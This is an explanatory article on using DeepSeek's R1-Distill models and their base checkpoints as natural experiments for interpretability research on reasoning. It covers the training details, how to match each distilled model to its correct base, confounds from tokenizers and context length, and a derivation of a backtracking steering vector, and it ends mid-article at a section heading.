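# DeepSeek-R1 distilled models as natural experiments on reasoning training

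## The distilled models, their bases and how they were trained

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, along with six much smaller models called R1-Distill (DeepSeek, 2025). R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that its training led it to write out a long stretch of working before giving an answer. It has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up a network). DeepSeek made the smaller models by taking existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family and training them further on text that R1 had written. It released its code and models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, study and modify them.

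The R1-Distill models and the models they started from are all public. Anyone studying what goes on inside a reasoning model can therefore run identical text through the same network before and after it learned to reason at length, and look for what changed. An R1-Distill model's base is the exact checkpoint (saved set of weights) from which it started, and the two together make a pair.

### What a reasoning model writes

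An ordinary chat model starts writing the solution to a competition problem almost immediately. R1 first writes a reasoning trace, a long working-out enclosed in a pair of tags, and then a short answer for the user. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) compares both kinds of model on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem (a token is a word or a piece of one) and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

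Giving GPT-4o more attempts helps little. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high school students, a majority vote over 64 attempts raised its score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that separate attempts cannot build on one another, whereas a model can return to an error and fix it within one long trace.

Two habits in these traces get most of the attention: backtracking and self-verification. Backtracking is abandoning a line of reasoning or a candidate answer to try another. Guo and colleagues print an example from an early version of the model, which was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice and got a messy fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. Self-verification is checking a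 result already reached, for instance by substituting a solution back into the problem.

Words such as "wait" and "hmm" often open backtracking, and researchers often count these hesitation tokens as a proxy for it because counting words is easier than judging reasoning. The proxy is imperfect because the same words can open self-verification, where a plan is checked but not abandoned. In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a supplement that reproduces a few samples of the training text. In one sample, a settled plan for a small program is followed by "Wait, any edge cases?", a check of the empty string, and the conclusion that the plan needs no change.

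### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict the next token of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek first used this base model for an experiment called R1-Zero, which relied on reinforcement learning alone. The model attempted a problem, a program checked the final answer but not the reasoning before it, and training made the kind of output that earned a reward more likely.

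For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0, with a further reward for using the tags properly. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then scored each response against its own group:

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

If all 16 responses use the tags properly and 4 have the right answer, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect on the weights. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

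The DeepSeek team also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found 5 to 7 times as many by the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. The team interprets this as the model learning particular forms of reflection at particular stages. That may be right, but these are counts, not rates per token, and responses grew longer during training. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the surge.

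R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To get from there to R1, DeepSeek:

- fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand cleaned-up traces;
- ran reinforcement learning again, now with a reward for staying in one language;
- used the resulting checkpoint to generate a much larger set of samples, and fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on that set;
- finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

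The clean-up of R1-Zero's traces matters for interpreting everything that later researchers found in the small models. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them to match, and people checked the output. R1-Zero had tended to use "we" or no pronoun at all, whereas R1 tends to use "I". The team says in the Nature supplement that R1's "vivid reasoning patterns primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". So when a distilled model writes in the first person about whether it has made a mistake, some of that voice is the result of a product decision. We can't tell from the wording alone how much of the underlying behaviour is too.

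### From R1 to the six small models

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning directly on small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their responses on AIME became longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a strong one, worked much better. For the R1-Distill models, DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning.

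In supervised fine-tuning, the small model is trained on finished samples, each a question followed by a full response. For every token of the response, training raises the probability of that token given all the text before it, by minimising −Σ log *p*(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). No program checks whether the small model's own answers are correct. If the teacher tried an approach that failed and then backtracked, the small model learns to reproduce the failed attempt as well as the backtracking.

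DeepSeek trained the small models on the same set of roughly 800,000 samples it had used in making R1. About three quarters were reasoning traces, which came from an intermediate checkpoint rather than the finished R1. DeepSeek went over the set two to three times in batches of 64, or between 25,000 and 38,000 updates of the weights if a batch means 64 samples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, fell over the run to a tenth of its initial value. DeepSeek ran no reinforcement learning on the small models, although Guo and colleagues expected that it would have improved them substantially. They wanted to show what distillation could do and left reinforcement learning on these models to other researchers.

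The table lists each model's base and initial learning rate from the Nature supplement, and the scores DeepSeek reported in early 2025. DeepSeek's model card lists the same six bases.

| R1-Distill model | Base | Initial learning rate | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
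| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |

MATH-500 consists of 500 competition-style math problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions. The number at the end of each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters.

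The six distilled models started from three kinds of base. The two smallest Qwen models started from versions that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, the 70B model from one that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and the other three from general models without that tuning. Two third-party pages list the wrong base. OpenRouter, a service for accessing hosted models, lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the 8B model, and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-R1* page for AMD hardware lists the general Qwen2.5-7B for the 7B model. A researcher who relied on either page would compare the wrong models and mix the effect of distillation with that of Meta's instruction tuning or Alibaba's mathematical training.

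DeepSeek's tables don't include scores for the six base models, so they don't show how much distillation improved each one. They do compare the distilled models with other companies' models. The 1.5B model beat GPT-4o (9.3%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%) on AIME, which was startling for a model of that size in January 2025. On GPQA Diamond it scored 33.8%, behind GPT-4o at 49.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 65.0%.

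A user's model card on Hugging Face, *Qwen2.5-Math-DeepSeekR1-Sens-7B*, gives a rough before-and-after comparison for the 7B pair. It lists an average accuracy of 45.3% with 755 tokens per response for the base, and 69.4% with 2,826 tokens for the R1-Distill model. The same user blended the two models' weights and reports 66.9% with only 701 tokens. These averages are self-reported by one uploader and deserve little weight, but if they are accurate, blending can keep most of the accuracy gain without the longer responses.

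DeepSeek's most informative comparison is between two models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled version scored 72.6% on AIME, while the version trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0%. Comparing the two models' internals would be valuable, but the list of released weights in the Nature supplement does not include the reinforcement-learning version.

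### Why a pair is a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, the researcher compares outcomes after someone else has decided, for their own reasons, who gets the treatment. The textbook example is John Snow's study of cholera in Victorian London, which compared neighbouring households supplied by different water companies. For the R1-Distill models, the treatment is DeepSeek's fine-tuning. DeepSeek applied it to demonstrate distillation, without consulting researchers who might want to analyse the resulting models.

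A pair of base and distilled models allows a cleaner comparison, in one respect, than any Snow could make. Households differ, and people change over time whether or not anyone treats them, but a model's weights stay the same unless someone changes them. Apart from some small changes that DeepSeek made to the models' configurations and tokenizers, every difference between Qwen2.5-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B comes from the fine-tuning.

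The fine-tuning changed many things at once, which makes its effects hard to separate. Researchers know that it was supervised training on R1's text, and they know the learning rate and number of passes, but they do not have the text. The same updates that taught a base to reason at length also taught it to answer questions in a chat format, use the tags, produce far longer responses and adopt R1's chatty first-person manner. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity just before the word "wait" in the R1-Distill model but not in its base. The fine-tuning certainly caused the difference, but comparing the two models does not by itself show whether the pattern belongs to backtracking or to the conversational style.

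A base model may also have been trained on reasoning traces before distillation. Because of this concern, Guo and colleagues ran a separate check on Qwen2-Math-7B, which they chose because it was released in August 2024, before output from OpenAI's first reasoning model could have appeared on the web. They don't claim that the bases of the R1-Distill models were free of such output.

DeepSeek used the same samples for all six pairs, so a finding that recurs in both a Qwen pair and a Llama pair is less likely to be a quirk of one family. Comparisons between sizes are less reliable. Among the Qwen models, the learning rate falls as size increases, and the two smallest also started from bases with extra mathematical training. A difference between the 7B and 14B pairs could therefore come from size, learning rate or the base's mathematical training.

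Researchers who want control over the training can run the experiment themselves. *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, a replication from Hugging Face, trains a modified Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 published traces from R1, so anyone can inspect all of the training data. Its training differs from DeepSeek's, though, so any conclusions it suggests about DeepSeek's 7B model are inferences. SemiAnalysis records that DeepSeek later repeated the recipe by training an 8B model from the newer Qwen3 family, which is not one of the six, on traces from an updated R1.

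### Why researchers still use them

Much stronger models have appeared since, so R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME score is no longer a reason to study it. In the paper's introduction, Guo and colleagues offered the small models as a resource for understanding the mechanisms behind long reasoning traces. Studying those mechanisms requires models that produce such traces, as these do. It also requires open weights from before and after the training, which rules out any model that its maker offers only as a service.

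The 7B model is also small enough to fit on one good consumer graphics card, taking up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. R1 and V3-Base are both public and could be compared with each other, but each would need about 1.3 terabytes at that precision, and the methods of this field involve running a network over the same text many times. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, also reported that other groups were applying R1's methods to existing models and to subjects beyond mathematics and code.

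The six pairs of base and distilled models are convenient to study, but the R1-Distill models learned to backtrack by imitation, whereas R1-Zero learned to do so through reward. The two training methods could produce similar or quite different mechanisms in the network, and studying only the six pairs cannot show which.

### The parts of the network and the tools for looking inside

All of these models are transformers. At every token position, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The network then converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

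Each layer makes two additions, the first from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the second from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position alone. Suppose a trace establishes that *n* = 12 and, two hundred tokens later, reaches "so *n*/3 =". Attention can carry the 12 forward, and MLPs can help turn "12 divided by 3" into 4. Real computations spread over many layers and are rarely this simple.

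Fine-tuning changed the weights but not the architecture, so the residual stream has the same width in a base model and its R1-Distill model. A residual-stream vector from one can therefore be inserted into the other, and much of the work on these pairs depends on this.

A direction is a vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept or behaviour. A common way to get one is to subtract averages. Collect the residual stream at many positions in French text and at many positions in English text, and compute

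*v* = mean(*h* in French) − mean(*h* in English),

where *h* is the stream at one position. If the method has worked, a new position that lies far along *v* is probably French. Steering is a test of whether the direction does anything: add it to the stream while the model is writing, *h* → *h* + α*v*, with α setting the strength, and see whether English prompts start to draw French replies. A large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model somehow, so a convincing steering result also needs random directions of the same length for comparison.

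A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. For example, a probe might take the activations *h* in the residual stream at the end of an intermediate result and estimate the probability that the result is correct as σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1 and *w* and *b* are learned in training. If the probe does well on new problems, the activations contain information about whether the result is correct, though the model may not use it.

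Both of those methods need someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, say 65,000 entries for a stream of 4,096 numbers:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), *ĥ* = *W*ₐ*f* + *b*ₐ

Here *f* holds one activation per dictionary entry, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Training makes *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping nearly all of *f* at zero, commonly by minimising ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ*f*, where λ sets how strongly activations are penalised. Each dictionary entry is a feature, which has its own direction and an activation on each token. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages where it is most active. If most of these are sentences in which someone corrects an earlier sum, "arithmetic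 correction" is a reasonable label, though the feature may respond just as strongly to the word "actually" in text without arithmetic, such as a recipe.

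## Choosing a pair and the text to run through it

All of these tools work on activations, so a researcher first has to choose two networks and the same input to run through both. A mistake at this stage rarely produces an error message, and the resulting difference between the networks looks like a finding about reasoning.

### Getting the base right

Taking the general Qwen2.5-7B as the base of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, instead of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adds a second effect to the measurement. Let *h*(D), *h*(M) and *h*(G) be the average activations of the distilled, mathematical and general models at the same layer on the same text. Then

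*h*(D) − *h*(G) = [*h*(D) − *h*(M)] + [*h*(M) − *h*(G)].

The first bracket is the effect of DeepSeek's fine-tuning, and the second is the effect of Alibaba's mathematical training. The error is largest for questions such as how much of the fine-tuning's effect is mathematical knowledge, because the second bracket is largely mathematical knowledge.

The three networks have the same number of layers and attention heads, so a comparison with the wrong base model still runs without errors. The settings below come from three configuration files on Hugging Face, including *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json*, a copy of the correct base's configuration. The last column describes a model that someone else built on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so it is only indirect evidence about DeepSeek's own file.

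| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (correct base) | Qwen2.5-7B (wrong base) | Derivative of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Attention heads | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Maximum positions | 4,096 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| RoPE base | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

These networks encode each token's position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers inside attention by an angle that grows with the position. At position *p*, pair *i* turns by *p* · θ^(−2*i*/*d*), where θ is the RoPE base and *d* is 128, the length of each head's vector. The slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn when θ is 10,000, and about 5 million when θ is 1,000,000. Some of the difference in attention between the R1-Distill model and the wrong base model would therefore come from the position encoding. A researcher who checked only the maximum number of positions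 in the table would match the R1-Distill model to the wrong base model.

The weights themselves offer a better check. Suppose DeepSeek's fine-tuning moved the true base's weights by *a*, and a rival candidate differs from the true base by *b*. The squared distance from the R1-Distill model to its true base is ‖*a*‖², and to the rival it is

‖*a* − *b*‖² = ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − 2*a*·*b*.

The rival is farther away unless *a* and *b* point largely the same way, so the nearest candidate is probably the base.

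The model that the 70B R1-Distill model was trained from could already hold a conversation, so comparing the two leaves out most of what a model must learn to answer questions at all. This helps isolate reasoning but makes the 70B pair a poor match for the 8B pair. If a feature for addressing the user is new in the 8B R1-Distill model but inherited in the 70B one, the likely reason is Meta's instruction tuning, not network size.

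Papers vary in how precisely they identify their base models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) correctly names its base as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) names the R1-Distill models it studied (1.5B, 7B and 14B), but its description of the method and results calls each one's counterpart only the "base model", and its abstract refers to "Qwen-series models".

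This matters for one of their results. They found that the 14B pair's features leaned more towards the distilled model than the smaller pairs' features did, and they suggest that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. If they compared each distilled model with its true base, the two smaller bases were mathematical checkpoints and the 14B base was a general one, so some of the 14B's extra features could represent mathematics that the smaller bases already had. If they used general models throughout, that explanation fails, but the differences within the two smaller pairs then reflect Alibaba's mathematical training as well as the distillation.

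### What DeepSeek changed besides the weights

DeepSeek's model card tells users to run the R1-Distill models with DeepSeek's own settings because the company adjusted the configurations and tokenizers. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number, which the network uses to look up a starting vector. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Why change the configuration of the tokenizer?*, Lingrui asked why the R1-Distill models reuse token numbers that already had a role in Qwen2.5. A DeepSeek representative replied that Qwen had reserved those tokens for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and that DeepSeek had replaced them for the reasoning model.

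The same token ID can therefore stand for an image marker in the base model and for part of DeepSeek's chat format in the R1-Distill model. If both models receive the same IDs, some of those IDs may have a different meaning in the base model or have rarely appeared in its training data. If both receive the same text instead, their token sequences can differ in length. The base model's tokenizer has no single token for a think tag (the marker around a reasoning trace), so it splits the tag into several ordinary tokens, and token positions no longer match after that point.

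The simplest remedy is to leave the markers out for both networks. But that can remove part of what the researcher wants to study, since Hu and colleagues found features that respond only to formatting tokens and help produce hesitation. The researcher can instead keep the markers and compare the networks only at positions where both received the same ordinary word.

Loading the tokenizer incorrectly can also corrupt the input. On DeepSeek's page for the 7B model, a user reported that version 5.7.0 of the Transformers library treated the model's tokenizer as a Llama tokenizer because a configuration field named that type. Spaces and line breaks vanished, so "an artificial intelligence assistant" became "anartificialintelligenceassistant". Loading the Qwen2 tokenizer explicitly fixed the problem. This is one user's report about one version, but it takes only a few seconds to check for the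 problem by encoding a paragraph, decoding it and comparing the result with the original.

The chat template, the pattern of markers that software wraps around a user's question, can also affect results. DeepSeek changed it after release so that it inserts the opening think tag itself. Neural Magic, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, had copied the 70B model before the change. In *Update tokenizer_config.json*, the user erichartford asked the company to adopt the new template because without the tag the model "often skips thinking". On the page for the 7B model, robinxw noted in *Update tokenizer_config.json* that once the template supplies the opening tag, the tag no longer appears in the response. A script that searches the response for both tags will then find no trace. Two studies of nominally the same model could therefore report different rates of reasoning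 because the researchers downloaded it in different weeks.

Context length is a more serious problem for the 7B pair. According to the configuration files, the base supports 4,096 positions. Hu and colleagues report that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses run to around 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 and around 13,000 on the 2025 AIME. The base would therefore run out of supported positions less than a third of the way through a typical AIME response. Beyond that point, odd activations in the base may only mean that it handles long inputs poorly.

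Hugging Face raised the RoPE base to 300,000 before training its own replication from the same base model, so that it could train on 32,000 tokens at a time. DeepSeek seems to have kept the RoPE base at 10,000 and raised only the context limit. A researcher can use only the first 4,096 tokens, but this leaves out the checks that come just before a final answer. Another option is to report early and late positions separately.

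The models in the 1.5B pair also store their embeddings differently, according to copies of their configurations on Hugging Face. The base ties its input and output embeddings, which means that one table both turns tokens into vectors and turns the final vector into token scores. The R1-Distill model has a separate table for each task. The extra table holds about 230 million numbers, and fine-tuning could change it independently. A researcher who subtracts one model's weights from the other's, or builds a hybrid model from both, has to decide what to do with this table because it has no separate counterpart in the base.

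### A control for learning to answer

Five of the six bases had no general instruction tuning. Such a model may respond to an exam question by writing another one. Alibaba recommends Qwen2.5-Math-7B for text completion and few-shot prompts, which begin with a few solved examples, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct for chat, according to documentation from PaddleNLP, a Chinese software toolkit.

When the same text is run through the base model, its instruction-tuned sibling and the R1-Distill model, the sibling can serve as a control for the tendency to answer questions. A feature missing from the base but present in the other two probably relates to answering questions. A feature found only in the R1-Distill model is a better candidate for reasoning, though it could still reflect R1's first-person style.

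Using an instruction-tuned sibling as the control can also remove too much. Instruction-tuned models learn from worked solutions as well, so the sibling might have picked up the habit of substituting an answer back into an equation. A researcher who discarded everything it shares with the distilled model would discard that habit too. Reporting results for the three models side by side is better than subtracting one model's results from another's.

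Hu and colleagues, Baek and Tegmark, and Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, all use a base model and an R1-Distill model for their main comparisons, without such a sibling. Their results about mechanisms may well hold with this extra control, but without it they have weaker grounds for claiming that a feature belongs to reasoning because it is absent from the base model.

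Prompting matters for the same reason. Hu and colleagues gave the base few-shot prompts and always took its most likely next token, but gave the R1-Distill model no examples and sampled from it with some randomness. This is a sensible way to get the best from each model, but solved examples also show a model how long an answer should be. In the same paper, few-shot prompts cut a hybrid model's average response from 1,237 tokens to 387 and its average accuracy from 29.4% to 14.7%. The hybrid was made by putting the base's MLPs into the R1-Distill model. Anyone comparing response lengths should therefore try the base with several prompts, including one with long examples.

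### Finding text to stand in for DeepSeek's

The ideal input would be DeepSeek's training samples, but these are not public. Researchers either use one of three substitutes or train a new model on an open corpus, in which case the model they study is no longer DeepSeek's.

One substitute is text that the R1-Distill model writes itself. It contains exactly the behaviour under study, as often as the model produces it, and the researcher can choose the problems. But it favours the R1-Distill model over the base. Across 5 million tokens of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's output, Hu and colleagues found that the base's most likely next token differed from the R1-Distill model's at 39.2% of positions. The two agree on most tokens because most tokens are easy to predict, but they disagree often enough that the base, writing on its own, would soon have produced different text. If positions were independent,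 which they aren't, the chance of agreeing 20 times in a row would be 0.608²⁰, or about 1 in 20,000.

OpenThoughts-114k is a public dataset of traces that R1 wrote for problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. It is probably the closest public match to DeepSeek's samples, though the questions, the filtering and the R1 checkpoint differ. Baek and Tegmark used 200 million tokens from it and 200 million tokens of general text from the RedPajama corpus. Without the general text, a feature that responds to the word "but" in any kind of writing could be mistaken for a feature of reconsidering.

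The third substitute, OpenThoughts3, contains traces by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Hu and colleagues trained on 50,000 of them, about 380 million tokens, of which 71% were mathematics, 21% code and 8% science. They dropped every sample of 10,000 tokens or more, which probably removed many of the hardest problems. QwQ-32B was also not the R1-Distill model's teacher, so a feature tied to a phrase characteristic of R1 might rarely activate on this text.

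The paper by Hu and colleagues includes a useful estimate of the effect of this mismatch. They took the hybrid model and trained all of its MLPs on the OpenThoughts3 text to imitate R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The rest of the hybrid already matched that model, so a perfect copy was possible in principle, but the hybrid's top prediction still differed at 8.5% of positions. They attribute such gaps to differences in the training data. That is plausible, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of a different author from the effect of using far fewer samples than DeepSeek did.

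All three substitutes are asymmetric because they make the base process reasoning traces it would seldom write. Early in a trace, the unexpected style is likely to make the base look less familiar with reasoning than it is. Later, the bias can reverse. Language models are good at continuing patterns, and Hu and colleagues found signs that earlier hesitation tokens in a trace make later ones more likely through the base's own weights. After 3,000 tokens of R1's prose, the base has in effect received a long few-shot prompt for hesitation. Activity in the base at the tenth "wait" is therefore weak evidence about what the base would do unprompted.

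Galichin and colleagues handled part of this problem by varying the model and the text separately. They worked with the Llama 8B pair and trained SAEs on all four combinations:

| | General text | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| Base | starting point | effect of the text alone |
| R1-Distill model | effect of the model alone | both together |

For an SAE on the R1-Distill model alone, they used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, as the general text. For the four-way comparison they switched to SlimPajama, which is closer to what the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, saw in training, because that model had never been tuned for conversation. If they had kept the chat logs, both kinds of text in the comparison would have been unfamiliar to the base model.

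The design shows whether a feature depends on the model, the text or the combination. But the traces are still less natural for the base than for the distilled model. To balance this, a researcher would also have to run text generated by the base through both models, so that each processes some of its own output and some of the other's.

### A comparison that is not before and after

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used methods that look similar but addressed a different question. They compared DeepSeek's later 8B model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers two models, on 100 million matched positions of web text and chat. The two models use different tokenizers, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first had to line up stretches of text that meant the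 same thing in both.

GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model differ in architecture, size, original training data and company policy, and neither descends from the other. Both had reasoning training, so the features they share could include much of its effect. The differences found had little to do with reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for identifying itself as ChatGPT and one for refusing requests over copyright, while the DeepSeek model had one for agreeing with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

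Jiralerspong and Bricken rightly make no claims about where these features came from. In a separate comparison, they found a feature similar to the last one in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so DeepSeek's model may have inherited it from the Qwen3 family instead of acquiring it during distillation. Testing this would require comparing DeepSeek's model with the exact Qwen3 checkpoint it started from.

### A checklist for the Llama 8B pair

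The Llama 8B pair is a good place to start because Meta built the base model, Llama 3.1, for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, which is long enough to fit whole traces. The preparation for this pair might go as follows.

1. Download Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Measure the distance between the R1-Distill model's weights and those of each Meta model. The plain version should be nearer, and if it isn't, one of the downloads is probably mislabelled.
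2. Fix the exact revision of every file and write it down. The version history in Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, a security-scanning page, lists three updates to the tokenizer configuration after the release.
3. Encode one complete trace with each model's tokenizer, decode it again and check that the spaces and line breaks survive. Then compare the two lists of token numbers. They should match on ordinary words, and any position where they differ should stay out of the comparison.
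4. Decide how to treat the chat format. For text that all three models will process, plain text without markers is fairest. When the R1-Distill model is writing its own traces, use DeepSeek's current template and remember that the opening tag will be in the prompt.
5. Collect four kinds of text: traces by the R1-Distill model, continuations that the base wrote for the same problems, traces from OpenThoughts-114k, and general web text such as SlimPajama. Set some problems aside now, so that a direction found on one set can face a test on another.
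6. Choose the layers before saving anything. At two bytes per number, one layer's residual stream for 10 million tokens takes up about 82 gigabytes per model. Galichin and colleagues worked mainly at layer 19 of 32, with windows of 1,024 tokens. Windows that short save memory, but they cut the link between a late check and the early step that it checks.
7. Run all three models on identical tokens, and record how often each one's top prediction matches the next token in each kind of text. If the base does far worse on traces than on web text, treat a feature's absence from the base with suspicion, because the base may simply be struggling with the input.

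## Deriving a backtracking direction from the distilled model

A researcher can start by looking for a direction that controls backtracking in the R1-Distill model alone. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this for the 1.5B and 14B Qwen models and the 8B Llama model in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They collected traces, labelled them by behaviour, averaged the activations at the labelled positions, subtracted the overall average and steered with the result. They used 500 tasks and three models, up from 300 tasks and two models in an earlier workshop version by Venhoff and colleagues.

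### Labelling the traces

Venhoff and colleagues read 100 traces by R1 and 100 answers by GPT-4o, and settled on six behaviours. The examples below paraphrase traces in their appendix about a riddle (what has cities but no houses?) and a card problem.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Restates the task and gives first thoughts | Says what the card problem asks for |
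| Deduction | Draws a conclusion from its current approach | Multiplies 52 by 51 |
| Knowledge augmentation | Brings in a recalled fact | Recalls that a deck has 13 hearts |
| Example testing | Tries out a case | Asks whether a dry riverbed fits the riddle |
| Uncertainty estimation | States how unsure it is | Calls its own idea a stretch |
| Backtracking | Abandons its approach for another | Gives up on real cities and considers things that depict them |

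Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 500 tasks, in ten categories from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The R1-Distill models answered them by always choosing the most likely next token, with a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer. That is enough for a riddle but far shorter than a typical trace for a competition problem, so these data provide little evidence about backtracking late in a long trace.

GPT-4o then received each trace with one-line definitions of the behaviours and returned the text with labels inserted, splitting any sentence that contained two behaviours. The labels have to be mapped back to tokens, so GPT-4o must copy the text exactly. In the paper's own example, the guess about a dry riverbed appears in the labelled trace but not in the unlabelled one. Either GPT-4o rewrote the text or the two versions come from different runs. Anyone repeating the procedure should compare the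 two strings automatically and drop the traces that differ.

Venhoff and colleagues also used the labels to compare five R1-Distill models with five models without reasoning training, on 100 tasks. The R1-Distill models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the others. A larger share of their sentences were backtracking, uncertainty or example testing, and a smaller share were recalled facts. Initialization and deduction had similar shares in both groups, so the team excluded them from the steering experiments. Most of the comparison models were instruction-tuned siblings of the bases, so this is not a before-and-after comparison. For the 1.5B comparison model, the paper's text lists the true base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but its chart lists Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

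### Subtracting the averages

For each labelled stretch of text, the team used the token just before it and up to 10 tokens in all. The preceding token is there to catch the point at which the model turns to the new behaviour. The direction for a behaviour at a given layer is

*u* = (1/|D₊|) Σ *ā*(p) − (1/|D|) Σ *a*(p),

where the first sum runs over D₊, the traces that contain the behaviour at least once, and the second over D, all the traces. *ā*(p) is the average residual stream over the labelled positions in trace p, and *a*(p) is the average over the whole trace. This is the difference-of-means method.

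Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers and there were three traces:

| Trace | Average at backtracking positions | Average over the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |
| B | (2, 6) | (1, 3) |
| C | no backtracking | (3, 1) |

The backtracking average is (3, 5) and the overall average is (2, 2), so *u* = (1, 3). Venhoff and colleagues then rescale *u* to the length of the overall average, √8 ≈ 2.83. The length of *u* is √10 ≈ 3.16, so the rescaled vector is about (0.89, 2.68). If the stream at some position is (2, 1) while the model is writing, adding the vector gives (2.89, 3.68) and subtracting it gives (1.11, −1.68). In this example the change is large, because the vector is as long as the average activation.

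It may seem odd to subtract the average of everything, backtracking included, instead of the average of the rest. It makes almost no difference. If a fraction *p* of positions are backtracking and every position counts equally, then

mean(backtracking) − mean(all) = (1 − *p*) × [mean(backtracking) − mean(rest)].

The two vectors point the same way, and rescaling removes the difference in length.

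The choice of token positions matters more. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tried different windows in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and got the strongest steering from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence. A vector taken there is more likely to capture what leads to backtracking than one averaged over the backtracking sentence itself, which will partly encode the word "wait".

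### Choosing the layer

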